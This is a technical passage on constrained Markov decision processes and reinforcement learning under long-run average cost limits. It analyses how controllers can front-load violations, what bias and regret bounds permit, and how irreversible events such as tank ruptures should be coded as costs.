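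The policies in later work resemble the plant's. *Controlled Markov Processes on the Infinite Planning Horizon* (Fernández-Gaucherand, Ghosh and Marcus, 1993) extends the weighted sum to general state spaces. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, its near-optimal policies follow an average-optimal policy after a finite time. In related work by Ghosh and Marcus on continuous-time diffusions, the controller follows the discounted-optimal policy until a fixed time and then switches to the average-optimal one.

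Replacing the constraint with a penalty on long-run cost would not prevent early violations. In a communicating MDP, a controller can get arbitrarily close to the best discounted reward and still achieve the best long-run average by maximizing discounted reward for long enough and then switching to a policy that optimizes the average. Giving the average more weight affects only how long the first phase must last to come within a given margin of the supremum, so it doesn't force the controller to sacrifice early reward.

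Mixed criteria have also been used in practice. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982), which Feinberg and Shwartz list as one of the first two papers on mixed criteria, describes a system for choosing maintenance on Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. The system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, but that figure covers the whole system and doesn't show how much the mixture of criteria contributed.

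If the constraint is discounted too, even at a different rate from the reward, an optimal policy exists whenever a feasible one does. Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) prove this in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, and also prove that one such optimal policy is stationary and nonrandomized from some step onward. Before that step, it randomizes using at most as many extra actions as there are constraints.

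Suppose the plant's hourly costs are weighted so that each hour counts 0.99999 times as much as the one before, the weights add up to one, and the weighted total must be at most 0.1. With the reward still discounted at 0.99, the controller maximizes its reward by running dirty for about 10,536 hours, or 1.2 years, and then running clean forever. All the violations still come first, but the constraint now limits how long they can last.

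### What stationary policies rule out

Designers often restrict controllers to stationary policies because, as Altman and Shwartz note, these policies need relatively little memory and there are many methods for computing them. The restriction also prevents the controller from exceeding the limit early and compensating later, because it must apply the same rule every time it is in a given state.

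The plant has only one state, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability q of running dirty. Its average cost is q and its discounted reward is (1 + q)/(1 − γ). The constraint requires q to be at most 0.1, so the best stationary policy has q = 0.1 and an expected cost of 0.1 in every hour, including the first. It earns 110 when γ = 0.99. Feasible policies that change over time can earn almost 200, so the controller gains nearly 90 from being able to time its violations.

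Restricting the controller in this way can therefore reduce its reward a lot. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) shows that even when every criterion is discounted, stationary policies can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount if the discount factors differ. A designer who wants to limit early cost may accept this loss, because some of the lost reward came from violations the designer never wanted.

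Stationary policies can still incur high costs in transient states. The pump's operator visits the state "new" only once, so a stationary policy can specify rough installation there without affecting the long-run average cost. If rough installation earns more, a controller that maximizes discounted reward will strictly prefer it. The total cost a run can accumulate this way depends on the costs of the transient states and how long the run stays in them.

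The agent in Savas and colleagues' example can even delay without tracking time. At each step it moves to the target with a small probability δ and otherwise waits. It eventually arrives with probability one, after 1/δ steps on average, and its discounted cost is δ/(1 − β(1 − δ)). With β = 0.99, the cost is about 0.091 when δ is 0.001 and about 0.0099 when δ is 0.0001. Reducing δ always lowers the cost, but at δ = 0 the agent never arrives, so no stationary policy is optimal either. Savas and colleagues prove that in every problem of this type, stationary policies can get as close as desired to the infimum, the greatest lower bound on feasible policies' discounted cost.

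In a finite unichain MDP, a best feasible stationary policy exists whenever any stationary policy is feasible, because a small change in a stationary policy's probabilities makes only a small change in its long-run average cost. In the example, however, waiting forever creates a second recurrent class, so the share of time outside the target jumps from 0 for every positive δ to 1 at δ = 0.

Whether a policy counts as stationary also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the state includes the plant's age in hours, capped at 1,000. "Dirty for 1,000 hours, then comply" is now a stationary policy, because the controller can read the time from the state. The ages below 1,000 are transient states, so their dirty hours have no weight in the long-run average. Designers may have good reasons to include age, such as differences in how new equipment behaves, but including it lets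 the controller time its violations again.

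## How large the early violations can be

For a stationary policy in a known model, the bias gives the size of the early excess cost. A controller that has to learn the model while it runs can do worse, and even the best general guarantees allow its total violation to grow with the length of the run.

### The excess-cost identity

Take a stationary policy in a unichain MDP, so that its long-run average cost g is the same from every starting state. Let c(s) be the expected cost of a step in state s under this policy, and p(s′|s) the probability that s′ comes next. The bias h satisfies

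g + h(s) = c(s) + Σ p(s′|s) h(s′)

for every state s. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, give the equation for rewards, and it has the same form for costs. Rearranged, it splits the expected cost of a step into the average g and the expected drop in bias from this state to the next. Over T steps, the biases of all the states in between cancel:

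expected cost over T steps = gT + h(start) − E[h(state after T steps)]

The equation fixes h only up to an added constant, which cancels out of the identity. The usual choice gives h a mean of zero under the stationary distribution. If the chain has no fixed period, the last term then shrinks to zero, so h(start) is the expected excess cost over the whole run, measured against the policy's own average. In a periodic chain the excess keeps cycling, and h(start) is its long-run mean. For example, a plant that runs dirty every tenth hour, starting with the first, has an excess of 0.9 after one hour. The excess then falls by 0.1 an hour until it reaches zero after hour ten, so its mean over the cycle, h(start), is 0.45.

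For the invented pump, the bias shows a large difference between careful and rough installation, although the average cost is 1/6 for both. Solving the equation gives a bias of −5/18 for "working" and 25/18 for "under repair", so a pump that starts under repair has an expected total cost only 5/3 higher than one that starts in working order. For "new", the bias is the cost of installation minus 4/9, which is about −0.44 for careful installation and about 999.56 for rough installation.

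The identity also gives the time a policy needs to recover from a bad start. If g is below the limit d, the expected running average falls to d after about h(start)/(d − g) steps. The pump's limit is 0.2, so after a rough installation this takes nearly 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years.

### A slow warm-up

In the pump the early cost is one bad hour. A moderate cost can do as much damage if the transient state is hard to leave. Suppose another invented machine costs 1 per hour while it warms up. At the end of each hour it leaves the warm-up state with probability p, and from then on it costs 0.05 per hour. The long-run average is 0.05 for every p above zero. The bias is zero once the machine has warmed up, so the equation for the warm-up state is

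0.05 + h = 1 + (1 − p)h

which gives h = 0.95/p. The warm-up lasts 1/p hours on average, and each of those hours costs 0.95 more than the long-run rate. With a limit of 0.1, the results are:

| Probability of leaving each hour (p) | Mean warm-up, hours | Expected excess cost | Hours until the expected running average falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95 | 1,900 |
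| 0.001 | 1,000 | 950 | 19,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 190,000 |

All four machines satisfy the constraint by the same comfortable margin in the long run, but the third takes more than two years for its expected running average to fall to the limit, and the fourth takes almost 22. As p approaches 0, the excess grows without bound. At p = 0 the machine never warms up, and its long-run average jumps to 1.

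A designer probably cares more about the excess over the limit than over the machine's own average. With p = 0.001, the expected hourly cost stays above 0.1 for about 2,940 hours, or four months. By then the expected total is about 753 above what the limit allows. This excess then shrinks by up to 0.05 an hour and reaches zero at hour 19,000. The plant with 1,000 dirty opening hours never eliminates its excess, because it has no slack below the limit.

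These figures are means over all possible runs, but single runs vary a lot. A run whose warm-up lasts L hours has an excess of 0.95L over the long-run rate, and its running average takes 19L hours to fall to 0.1. With p = 0.001, one run in twenty has a warm-up of about 3,000 hours or more, so it stays above the limit for at least six and a half years.

### How long a policy can stay in transient states

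Zurek and Chen study how many simulated transitions an algorithm needs to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. For weakly communicating MDPs, the number is about SAH/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the span of the best policy's bias, its largest value minus its smallest. For general MDPs, they prove that H alone is not enough to bound this number. They add a transient-time parameter B, an upper bound on the expected number of steps to reach a recurrent state from any starting state under any deterministic stationary policy. The number of transitions then becomes about SA(B + H)/ε², and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

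Their result concerns learning without constraints, but B also helps bound early violations. If every cost lies between 0 and 1, a deterministic policy's expected excess while in transient states is at most B(1 − g). For the warm-up machine, B is 1/p and this bound is exact.

The bound does not extend to randomized policies. Suppose a machine starts in a warm-up state, and each hour its controller can choose to stay there or leave, and leaving always works. A deterministic policy either leaves after one hour or stays forever. Staying forever makes the warm-up state recurrent, so those hours don't count as transient time, and B is 1. But a policy that leaves with probability 0.001 each hour spends an average of 1,000 hours in the warm-up state, which is then transient. Constrained problems often need randomized policies, and a small B does not limit how long those policies spend in transient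 states.

The span H has a similar limitation. Zurek and Chen note that it is at most the MDP's diameter, the expected time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. This bound holds for the policy that maximizes average reward, which gains by leaving a poor state quickly. A controller that discounts later rewards and earns more in the warm-up state gains by staying there, and the cost bias of its policy can be far larger than the diameter.

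### Criteria that separate equal averages

The theory of undiscounted MDPs ranks policies by increasingly strict criteria, which Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021) give for costs in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*. A gain-optimal policy has the lowest long-run average cost. A bias-optimal policy also minimizes the expected sum, over all steps, of cost minus that average. The strictest criterion, Blackwell optimality, requires a single policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

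Overtaking optimality instead compares running totals, and for costs the lower total is better. For the lingering machine, leaving probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 give equal averages but biases of 9.5 and 950. The higher probability also gives a lower expected total at the end of every hour after the first, so it is better under both criteria. When rewards alternate, as in Jonsson's example, bias can rank two policies that overtaking optimality cannot.

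Is bias just one tie-breaker among many? Jonsson gives an argument that it isn't, using five axioms for ranking streams of rewards:

- Raising the reward in any period makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference.
- If one stream is better over every sufficiently long finite horizon, it is at least as good overall.
- Delaying two streams by one period and giving both the same first reward does not change their order.
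- Adding the same stream to both does not change their order either.

Long-run average reward violates the first axiom. Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies all five axioms, any stationary policy it ranks highest among stationary policies is also average-overtaking optimal among them. In finite MDPs, average-overtaking optimality is equivalent to bias optimality, so anyone who accepts the axioms and wants a best stationary policy must choose a bias-optimal one.

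The second axiom is the questionable one for early violations, because it treats a bad first hour and a bad hour ten years later as equally bad. That is reasonable for a pollutant that stays in a river, but not for an owner who discounts money or a designer who thinks early failures are worse because operators don't yet know how to respond to them.

### Capping the early excess

Bias optimality selects a policy, but a designer who wants to limit early cost can also use the bias as a second constraint:

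g ≤ d and h(start) ≤ b

where h is the cost bias and b is the largest acceptable excess. In the lingering machine, b = 100 requires a leaving probability of at least 0.0095, and so a mean warm-up of at most about 105 hours. If warm-up hours earn the controller more, it will choose 0.0095 exactly, but it can't go lower. To limit the expected excess after every number of steps and not only in the long run, the designer can require h(start) minus the smallest bias of any state to be at most b. In this machine the smallest bias is zero, so the two conditions are the same.

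A cap on bias can reject the better controller, because bias measures each policy's cost against that policy's own long-run average. Suppose the alternative to the warm-up machine at p = 0.001 is a machine that costs 0.1 every hour. This second machine has a bias of zero and passes any cap, while the warm-up machine has a bias of 950 and fails a cap of 100. Yet after 19,000 hours the warm-up machine has the lower expected total cost, and the gap keeps growing forever.

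The designer can avoid this by measuring the excess against the limit, requiring the expected total cost after T steps to be at most dT + b for every T. The warm-up machine's excess over the limit peaks at about 753, so it passes with b = 800, although its bias of 950 would exceed a bias cap of 800.

This rule also applies to policies that change over time, and under it the plant again has an optimal policy when its owner discounts rewards at 0.99 an hour. With b = 100, the plant can run dirty for only 111 hours before it has to cut back to running dirty about one hour in ten. Violating as early as the rule permits is optimal and earns about 170.5, compared with 110 for keeping to the limit from the start.

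Control engineers have built a similar allowance into working algorithms. *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC* (Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, 2011) uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a fixed number N of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At time t, for a single cost with limit d, the cost so far plus the cost of the plan must be at most d(t + N) + w. The constant w explicitly allows for early excess.

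In a variant, the allowance grows with time as w(1 + t^α), where 0 ≤ α < 1. Angeli and colleagues prove that the long-run average still meets the limit, because t^α becomes negligible relative to t. But the growing allowance gives a weaker guarantee. Their application is a chemical reactor that produces more when it oscillates than when it runs steadily. To make it settle anyway, the cost is set to the squared distance from the best steady state and the limit to zero. A fixed allowance then caps the total squared distance, which forces the reactor to converge. With a growing allowance, the reactor could keep making large departures forever, provided they became rare enough.

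The simulations also show why a controller uses whatever allowance it has. A larger w let the reactor spend more time in the profitable oscillation, so it took longer to settle and its output was better until it did.

### Controllers that have to learn

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning controller starts without them, so it can't compute g or h for any policy.

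Researchers measure its performance with two totals:

Regret(T) = T × (best feasible average reward) − (reward earned in T steps)

Violation(T) = (cost incurred in T steps) − dT

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the optimal feasible policy. Violation is the learner's excess cost over the limit, the same quantity calculated for known policies in the previous examples. If violation grows more slowly than T, Violation(T)/T tends to zero and the long-run average cost meets the limit.

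*Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) splits the violation into three parts. First, the learner may have the wrong model and choose a policy that complies only in that model. Second, the policy's average cost differs between the model and the real system. Third, the costs that occur differ from the policy's average because of chance and the system's current state.

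Chance alone can produce a violation of order √T. If the controller knows everything and runs the plant dirty with probability 0.1 each hour, the expected violation is zero, but its standard deviation is 0.3√T, which is 300 dirty hours after a million hours and 3,000 after a hundred million.

Agarwal and colleagues' learning algorithm works in epochs. At the start of each one, it draws a random model from those that fit the data so far and solves the constrained linear program for that model. If no policy meets the limit in that model, the program has no solution, and the algorithm drops the constraint for that epoch. They prove that the total violation is still at most of order √T, but we can infer little about any particular period from a guarantee of this kind, because the algorithm may run for a whole epoch without the constraint.

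### From T^(2/3) to √T

The 2021 proof covers ergodic MDPs, in which every policy keeps visiting every state. This makes learning easier because the controller gathers data about the whole system whatever it does. Singh and colleagues had earlier proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3) in communicating MDPs. In their 2024 survey, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai report that model-based algorithms had reached regret of order √T with zero violation in ergodic MDPs, while methods that search over large families of policies, such as neural networks, had reached T^(4/5) for both regret and violation. The best result they present for weakly communicating MDPs is T^(2/3).

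With every constant set to one, a √T bound permits a violation of 1,000 over a million steps, a T^(2/3) bound permits 10,000, and a T^(4/5) bound permits about 63,000.

Weakly communicating MDPs are harder because a learner may settle into one part of the system and gather no data about the rest. Algorithms with √T guarantees existed for them by 2023, but these algorithms required solving planning problems for which nobody had an efficient method. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, present what they believe is the first computationally efficient algorithm to achieve order √T for both regret and violation in these MDPs. Up to logarithmic factors, this rate is the best possible for an algorithm that has to control both.

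Earlier efficient methods used a multiplier, like the λ of Beutler and Ross, and adjusted it as violations accumulated. Each adjustment changes the reward the controller tries to maximize, which also changes the estimated value of every state. The errors from these changes led to the slower rate.

Yu and colleagues keep the reward function fixed and add a variable z to the state, which records the violation so far. In a related method, a safety budget stored in the state triggers an infinite penalty once the controller has spent it. Here the penalty is finite. A step that moves the record from z to z′ earns r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where Φ is the Huber potential:

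- Φ(z) = 0 when z is at most 0
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) when z is between 0 and W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) when z is above W

Another unit of cost therefore adds no penalty while the controller has a surplus. The penalty per unit rises as the controller's debt grows, and is Λ once the debt exceeds W. The changes in Φ add up to its final value, so the total modified reward is the total ordinary reward minus Φ of the final debt. Because the penalty per unit never exceeds Λ, the modified reward stays bounded, and the proof can use techniques from unconstrained learning.

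The algorithm divides the run into √T episodes of √T steps each, without resetting the system between them. Before each episode it estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans to the end of the episode. Yu and colleagues prove that with high probability, the regret and violation at step T are at most on the order of √T. Both bounds contain the factor S²A and the spans of several bias functions, so they are larger for systems that take longer to recover from a bad state.

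The theorem assumes a finite, weakly communicating MDP with an optimal stationary policy whose averages don't depend on the starting state. It also assumes that the controller knows the rewards and costs of every action but not the transition probabilities. Some stationary policy must keep its average cost below the limit by a positive margin κ (Slater's condition). The algorithm needs κ, the number of steps T and two of the bias spans as inputs. An engineer with an unfamiliar system may not know these spans, since they depend on the transition probabilities that the controller has to learn.

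"Efficient" means here that the computing time grows as a polynomial, of order S²A × T^(5/2). For a million steps, T^(5/2) is already 10¹⁵.

Some of the permitted violation comes from the penalty and would occur even with nothing left to learn. In the plant example with T = 1,000,000, subtracting 1 from the rewards makes a dirty hour earn 1 and a clean hour earn 0. Running clean keeps the plant 0.1 below the limit, so κ = 0.1. Yu and colleagues set Λ = 2/κ = 20 and W = √T = 1,000, so Φ(z) = 0.01z² for debts up to 1,000.

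Suppose the controller plans its first 1,000-hour episode exactly, without the bonus for rare actions. If it runs dirty for n hours, it ends the episode with a debt of n − 100 and a modified reward of n − 0.01(n − 100)². This reward is highest at n = 150, so the controller exceeds its allowance by 50 hours. In each later episode it runs dirty for exactly 100 hours, so the debt stays at 50. For a run of a hundred million hours, the same calculation gives a debt of 500.

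### What a bound of order √T allows

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a learner's violation after T steps is at most 50√T, and that each step can exceed the limit by at most 1.

| Steps (T) | Permitted violation (50√T) | Permitted violation per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.050 |
| 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.005 |

As a run gets longer, the permitted average violation shrinks towards zero, but the permitted total grows without limit. Up to step 2,500, the bound permits the largest possible violation at every step, so it guarantees nothing. A run of a million steps could violate the constraint by the maximum amount for its first 50,000 steps and meet the constraint exactly afterwards. In a run of a hundred million steps, the maximum violation could last for the first 500,000.

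The factor of 50 is not especially pessimistic. With 10 states and 2 actions, S²A is 200 even without the bias spans and logarithms, and a bound of 200√T guarantees nothing until step 40,000.

When an algorithm takes T as an input, as this one does, the theorem limits the violation at the planned end of the run but doesn't directly limit it halfway through. By contrast, a known stationary policy's expected excess over its own average in a finite unichain MDP never exceeds the span of its cost bias, however long the policy runs.

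A learner's violations may be much smaller than its proven upper bound. Yu and colleagues ran their algorithm ten times for 32,000 steps on a small constrained problem, and its violation grew more slowly than the number of steps. The violations of two earlier algorithms, by Chen and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, grew linearly over the same period. The algorithm by Chen and colleagues earned more reward than the best feasible policy, which was possible only because it broke the limit. A guarantee about the rate of growth for large T is compatible with either linear or slower growth over the first 32,000 steps.

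Some systems permit a much stronger guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that controls how often a forecaster's prediction sets miss the true value. If the target miss rate is α, the method uses a working rate α_t, which it changes after each prediction by η(α − err_t), where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss therefore makes the next set wider. If α_t falls below zero, the set contains every possible value and can't miss, so α_t always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the changes shows that after T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η)/(ηT), whatever process generates the data. With α and the starting rate α₁ both at 0.1 and η at 0.005, the values in the paper's experiments, the bound is 181/T, or 0.0181 after 10,000 predictions. Most of this allowance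 is for missing too rarely. The same calculation limits the number of misses to 0.1T + 21 at every T, an excess of at most 21. The method can guarantee a constant limit on the excess because it always has a known action that prevents a miss, which the learner in an unknown MDP lacks. However, a set containing every possible value gives the user no information. The 21 excess misses can also occur close together, and *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) later bounded the error over shorter periods.

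### Net violation and positive violation

All these bounds concern net violation, in which steps below the limit cancel steps above it. A learner can therefore have zero violation after a poor start if it then aims slightly below the limit, with a margin that shrinks over time. If the margin at step t is proportional to √(ln t / t), as in one algorithm that Aggarwal and colleagues describe, the margins add up to order √(T ln T) by step T, which is enough to offset early violations of order √T. A result of zero means only that later steps below the limit offset the early violations, not that those violations never happened.

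In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the net total "soft" violation and contrast it with "hard" violation, which adds up only the positive amounts. They study repeated episodes with discounted costs, so each amount is the expected shortfall of the policy used in one episode. If the policies used in odd episodes break the limit by 0.5 and those used in even episodes meet it with 0.5 to spare, the soft violation after a million episodes is zero and the hard violation is 250,000. Hard violation is never smaller than soft violation, so any upper bound on hard violation also applies to soft violation.

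Soft violation is the standard measure for long-run average constraints, as Zhou and colleagues note. It suits these constraints because counting only the positive amounts at every step would penalize controllers that do exactly what the designer asked. The plant that runs dirty every tenth hour exceeds the limit by 0.9 in each dirty hour, so its hourly hard violation reaches 90,000 after a million hours, even though it uses exactly its allowance. Hard violation makes sense only when computed over periods within which the designer is willing to let costs cancel.

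One could instead count, at each step, the amount by which the current policy's long-run average cost exceeds the limit. The plant's fixed coin toss would then have a hard violation of zero. The warm-up machine at p = 0.001 would too, because its long-run average is 0.05, so this measure would again leave out the 950 units of excess cost in the machine's transient state.

Recent bounds on hard violation match those on soft violation in some episodic problems. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) prove bounds of order √K on both over K episodes without Slater's condition, even when the costs and limits change unpredictably between episodes. The system restarts after each episode in their setting, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a continuing run. A bound on hard violation also doesn't limit when the violations occur. The controller can't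 cancel them later, but they can still all come at the beginning.

The bounds on violation are also larger when they include the actions the learner takes to gather data. Zhou and colleagues separate the policies that their algorithm outputs from those it executes while exploring, because a robot can collide with something during training even if its final policy is safe. For the output policies, soft and hard violation are both of order √K. Counting exploratory actions raises the soft bound to K^(3/4) and the hard bound to K^(7/8). With constants set to one and K equal to a million, the soft bound rises from 1,000 to about 32,000 and the hard bound from 1,000 to about 178,000. These bounds still leave out some of the steps the learner takes to reach the states it wants to sample.

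## When an early action cannot be undone

The costs of the first N steps don't affect a long-run average, but the state the system is in after those steps can. A controller can therefore violate the limit for N steps and still satisfy the constraint only if, from the state it has reached, it can keep the long-run average within the limit.

### Why a communicating system can always comply later

In a finite communicating MDP where some policy meets the limit d from the starting state, the controller can still comply whatever it did in the first N steps. It can return to the starting state and then follow that policy as if the run had just begun.

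The expected return time R is finite. Let S be the number of states, and let the controller pick at random among all available actions. From any other state, some path of at most S − 1 steps leads to the start, and random picking follows that path with positive probability. Let ρ be the smallest of these probabilities. In every block of S − 1 steps, the controller reaches the start with probability at least ρ, so R is at most (S − 1)/ρ.

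Suppose every cost lies between 0 and C, and write V(T) for the feasible policy's expected total cost over its first T steps. Then

expected total cost over T steps ≤ C(N + R) + V(T)

V(T) is at least the cost of the part of the feasible policy that fits in after the return, because costs are never negative. (If some are, we can add the same constant to every cost and to d.) When we divide by T, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and the lim sup of V(T)/T is at most d. The same reasoning shows that the controller keeps the feasible policy's long-run average reward.

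The conclusion extends to weakly communicating MDPs, and so to unichain ones. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that weak communication makes the best long-run average the same from every starting state. So if an average cost of at most d is achievable from one state, it is achievable from every state, including the one where the prefix ends.

A finite return time can still be much longer than the system's life. Suppose an early spill contaminates a river, which costs 1 an hour until the river clears, and the river clears with probability r each hour. As with the slow warm-up, the long-run average cost is 0 for any r above 0 and 1 when r = 0. If r is one in ten million, the mean time to clear is about 1,100 years, so after 20 years the river is still contaminated in 98 per cent of runs. Over those 20 years it barely differs from a river that never clears, but a long-run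 average limit below 1 allows the first spill and rules out the second.

### A rupture charged once or charged every hour

In a multichain MDP, an action may lead to states from which the controller cannot return. Suppose an operator fills a storage tank in its first hour. Slow filling is safe, while fast filling ruptures the tank with probability q. A rupture closes the plant forever. If the tank survives, the plant runs forever at no cost.

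The designer could assign a cost of 1,000 to the rupture when it happens and zero to the closed plant afterwards. The expected running average after T hours is then 1,000q/T, which tends to zero as T grows, so the long-run average is zero for every q, including q = 1.

Alternatively, the designer could charge 1 for every hour from the rupture onward. A run with a rupture then has an average of 1, a run without one has an average of 0, and the expected average is q. With a limit of 0.1, the operator may fill the tank fast only if the chance of a rupture is at most 10 per cent. (A constraint that each run must satisfy would not allow even that.)

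The two codings give the same expected total after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. They describe the same physical event, so only the designer's choice of coding determines whether the constraint allows fast filling.

Because a rupture is charged only once, it can even help the plant comply. Suppose the surviving plant pollutes at a cost of 0.2 an hour and has no cleaner mode, so it can't meet a limit of 0.1 while running. If the tank ruptures with probability 0.5, half the runs end in a closed plant that incurs no further cost, and the expected long-run average falls to 0.1.

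The one-off charge disappears from the long-run average only because the damage is permanent. Suppose instead that the tank ruptures with probability 0.0001 in each hour of operation, and that the owner takes 1,000 hours to rebuild it after each rupture. Each cycle then averages 10,000 hours of operation and 1,000 hours of rebuilding, with one charge of 1,000 for the rupture. The long-run average cost is 1,000/11,000, or about 0.091, which is close to the limit. If the owner could never rebuild the tank, the average would be zero, although the damage would be worse.

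### One-time risks and hourly risks

An hourly charge works well for a risk that the operator takes once, because the expected average equals the probability of disaster. But if the tank has the same positive chance of rupturing every hour, it eventually ruptures with probability one. The hourly charge then gives a long-run average of 1 however small that chance is, while the one-off charge still gives 0.

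| Chance of rupture per hour | Mean time to rupture | Chance of rupture within 20 years | Expected average over 20 years, hourly charge | Long-run average, hourly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years | over 99.9% | 0.943 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 114 years | 16% | 0.083 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 114,000 years | 0.02% | 0.0001 | 1 |

With an hourly charge, all three plants fail any limit below 1, but with a one-off charge they all meet any limit. Most designers would want to reject the first plant and accept the third, and the long-run average does not do this with either charge.

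The hourly charge caps the probability that the tank ever ruptures, no matter when the operator takes the risk. If the limit is 0.1 and there are no other costs, that probability can be at most 0.1. An operator who takes a one-in-a-million risk each hour can do so for about 105,000 hours, or 12 years, and must then stop taking any risk. The operator could also keep taking risks forever if they shrink quickly enough. For example, a risk of 0.06/t² in hour t adds up to less than 0.1 over all time.

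### Which coding to choose

The choice between a one-off charge and an hourly charge should depend on the harm. If a rupture destroys equipment worth a fixed sum, a one-off charge records the loss accurately, but a long-run average is the wrong way to limit it. If a rupture permanently contaminates a site or ends a service that people rely on, the harm continues, and an hourly charge describes it more accurately.

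To make a permanent rupture count in a long-run average, a designer has to use the hourly charge and choose its size. If the probability of rupture is q, a charge of h per hour adds qh to the expected average, so a limit of 0.1 allows a rupture probability of up to 0.1/h. At h = 1, one plant in ten may rupture. Reducing this to one in a thousand requires h = 100.

A single budget for ruptures and ordinary pollution creates another difficulty. If the surviving plant has an average cost of g, the constraint is

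qh + (1 − q)g ≤ d

With h = 100 and d = 0.1, a plant with g = 0.1 can't risk a rupture at all, while one that cuts g to 0.05 may accept a rupture probability of about 0.0005. A plant that pollutes less is therefore allowed a higher risk of rupture. The designer can prevent this by giving ruptures a separate constraint, with a cost of 1 in each hour after a rupture and a limit equal to the largest acceptable probability of rupture. The designer then doesn't have to express the harm of a rupture in units of pollution.

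None of this solves the problem of a small constant risk. To address it, the designer has to decide how long the plant will run and limit the probability of a rupture over that period.

### Policies for choices that happen once

Irreversible actions also change the kind of policy the controller needs. Suppose a plant starts with an old burner, which costs 1 and earns 2 an hour. The operator can convert it to a clean burner, which costs 0 and earns 1 an hour, but can never convert it back. The limit on average cost is 0.1.

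A stationary policy with any chance of converting eventually converts on every run and earns an average reward of 1, while one that never converts violates the cost limit. As in the earlier example with a state the system can never leave, a single random choice does better. If the operator converts with probability 0.9 in the first hour and otherwise keeps the old burner forever, the expected average cost is 0.1 and the expected average reward is 1.1.

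Hordijk and Kallenberg, who proved that multichain problems can need such policies, also give conditions in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* under which a stationary policy is enough. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) uses a two-state example with the same structure as the burner to show that stationary policies may not even come close to the optimum. This contradicts an earlier paper's claim that they always can.

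However, the policy only has to depart slightly from stationarity. In *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Krass and Vrieze (2002) show how to construct a policy that produces any achievable set of long-run frequencies. The controller follows one stationary policy, then switches once, at a random time, to another. For the burner, the first policy converts with probability 0.9, the switch comes after one hour, and the second policy leaves the burner alone. They also show that a stationary policy is always enough if the designer adds certain states and actions to the model. For the burner, one extra state to record that the operator has decided to keep it would be enough.

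Brázdil and colleagues prove a similar result for constraints on expected averages. The controller only needs to remember whether it has switched yet. Before the switch, it steers the run into one of several regions, each a set of states that the controller can travel between without leaving the set. After the switch, it stays in the region and takes each action at a chosen frequency.

Their linear program shows exactly which parts of the early period matter. Let y(s,a) be the expected number of times the controller takes action a in state s before switching, and w(s) the probability that it switches in state s. For every state s,

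[1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + Σ p(s|s′,a) y(s′,a) = Σₐ y(s,a) + w(s)

The left side is the expected number of times the system enters s before the switch, counting the start as an entry. The right side is the expected number of times the controller acts there, plus the probability that it switches there. Another equation requires w and the long-run shares x(s,a) to have the same total in each region. The cost constraint, Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d, contains x but not y.

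For the burner, y(old, convert) = 0.9, w(old) = 0.1 and w(new) = 0.9, and the two w values are also the long-run shares of the old and new burners. If the conversion cost 1,000, the expected cost before the switch would be 900, but the program would not include it anywhere. For the tank, the rupture probability q equals w(closed), and so equals the long-run share of the closed plant. A charge for each closed hour is multiplied by that share, while a one-off charge would be multiplied only by y.

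When every choice is reversible, the controller can keep switching between policies. Ma and Makowski analyse a policy that alternates between two stationary policies to steer a run's average cost to a chosen value. Their result needs a recurrence condition because, without one, an early action can make that value unreachable. For example, once the operator has converted the burner, no later adjustment can raise the average cost from 0 to 0.1.

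### Stays that grow forever

There may be no stationary optimum even when every action is reversible. In a variant of the original plant, switching modes takes an hour, costs 1 and earns nothing. A clean hour still costs 0 and earns 1, and a dirty hour costs 1 and earns 2. This plant is communicating, because the controller can always switch between the clean and dirty modes.

In a clean or dirty hour the reward is one more than the cost, and in a changeover hour it is one less. Whenever these averages exist,

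average reward = 1 + average cost − 2 × (share of changeover hours)

With a limit of 0.1, the average reward can't exceed 1.1. To reach 1.1, the controller must use its whole cost allowance and keep the long-run share of hours spent on changeovers at zero.

If the limit applies only to the expected average, the controller can achieve this with a single random choice, switching to dirty mode forever with probability 0.1 and otherwise running clean forever. One run in ten then has an average cost of 1. If every run has to comply, the controller must keep switching between the two modes in each run, but less and less often.

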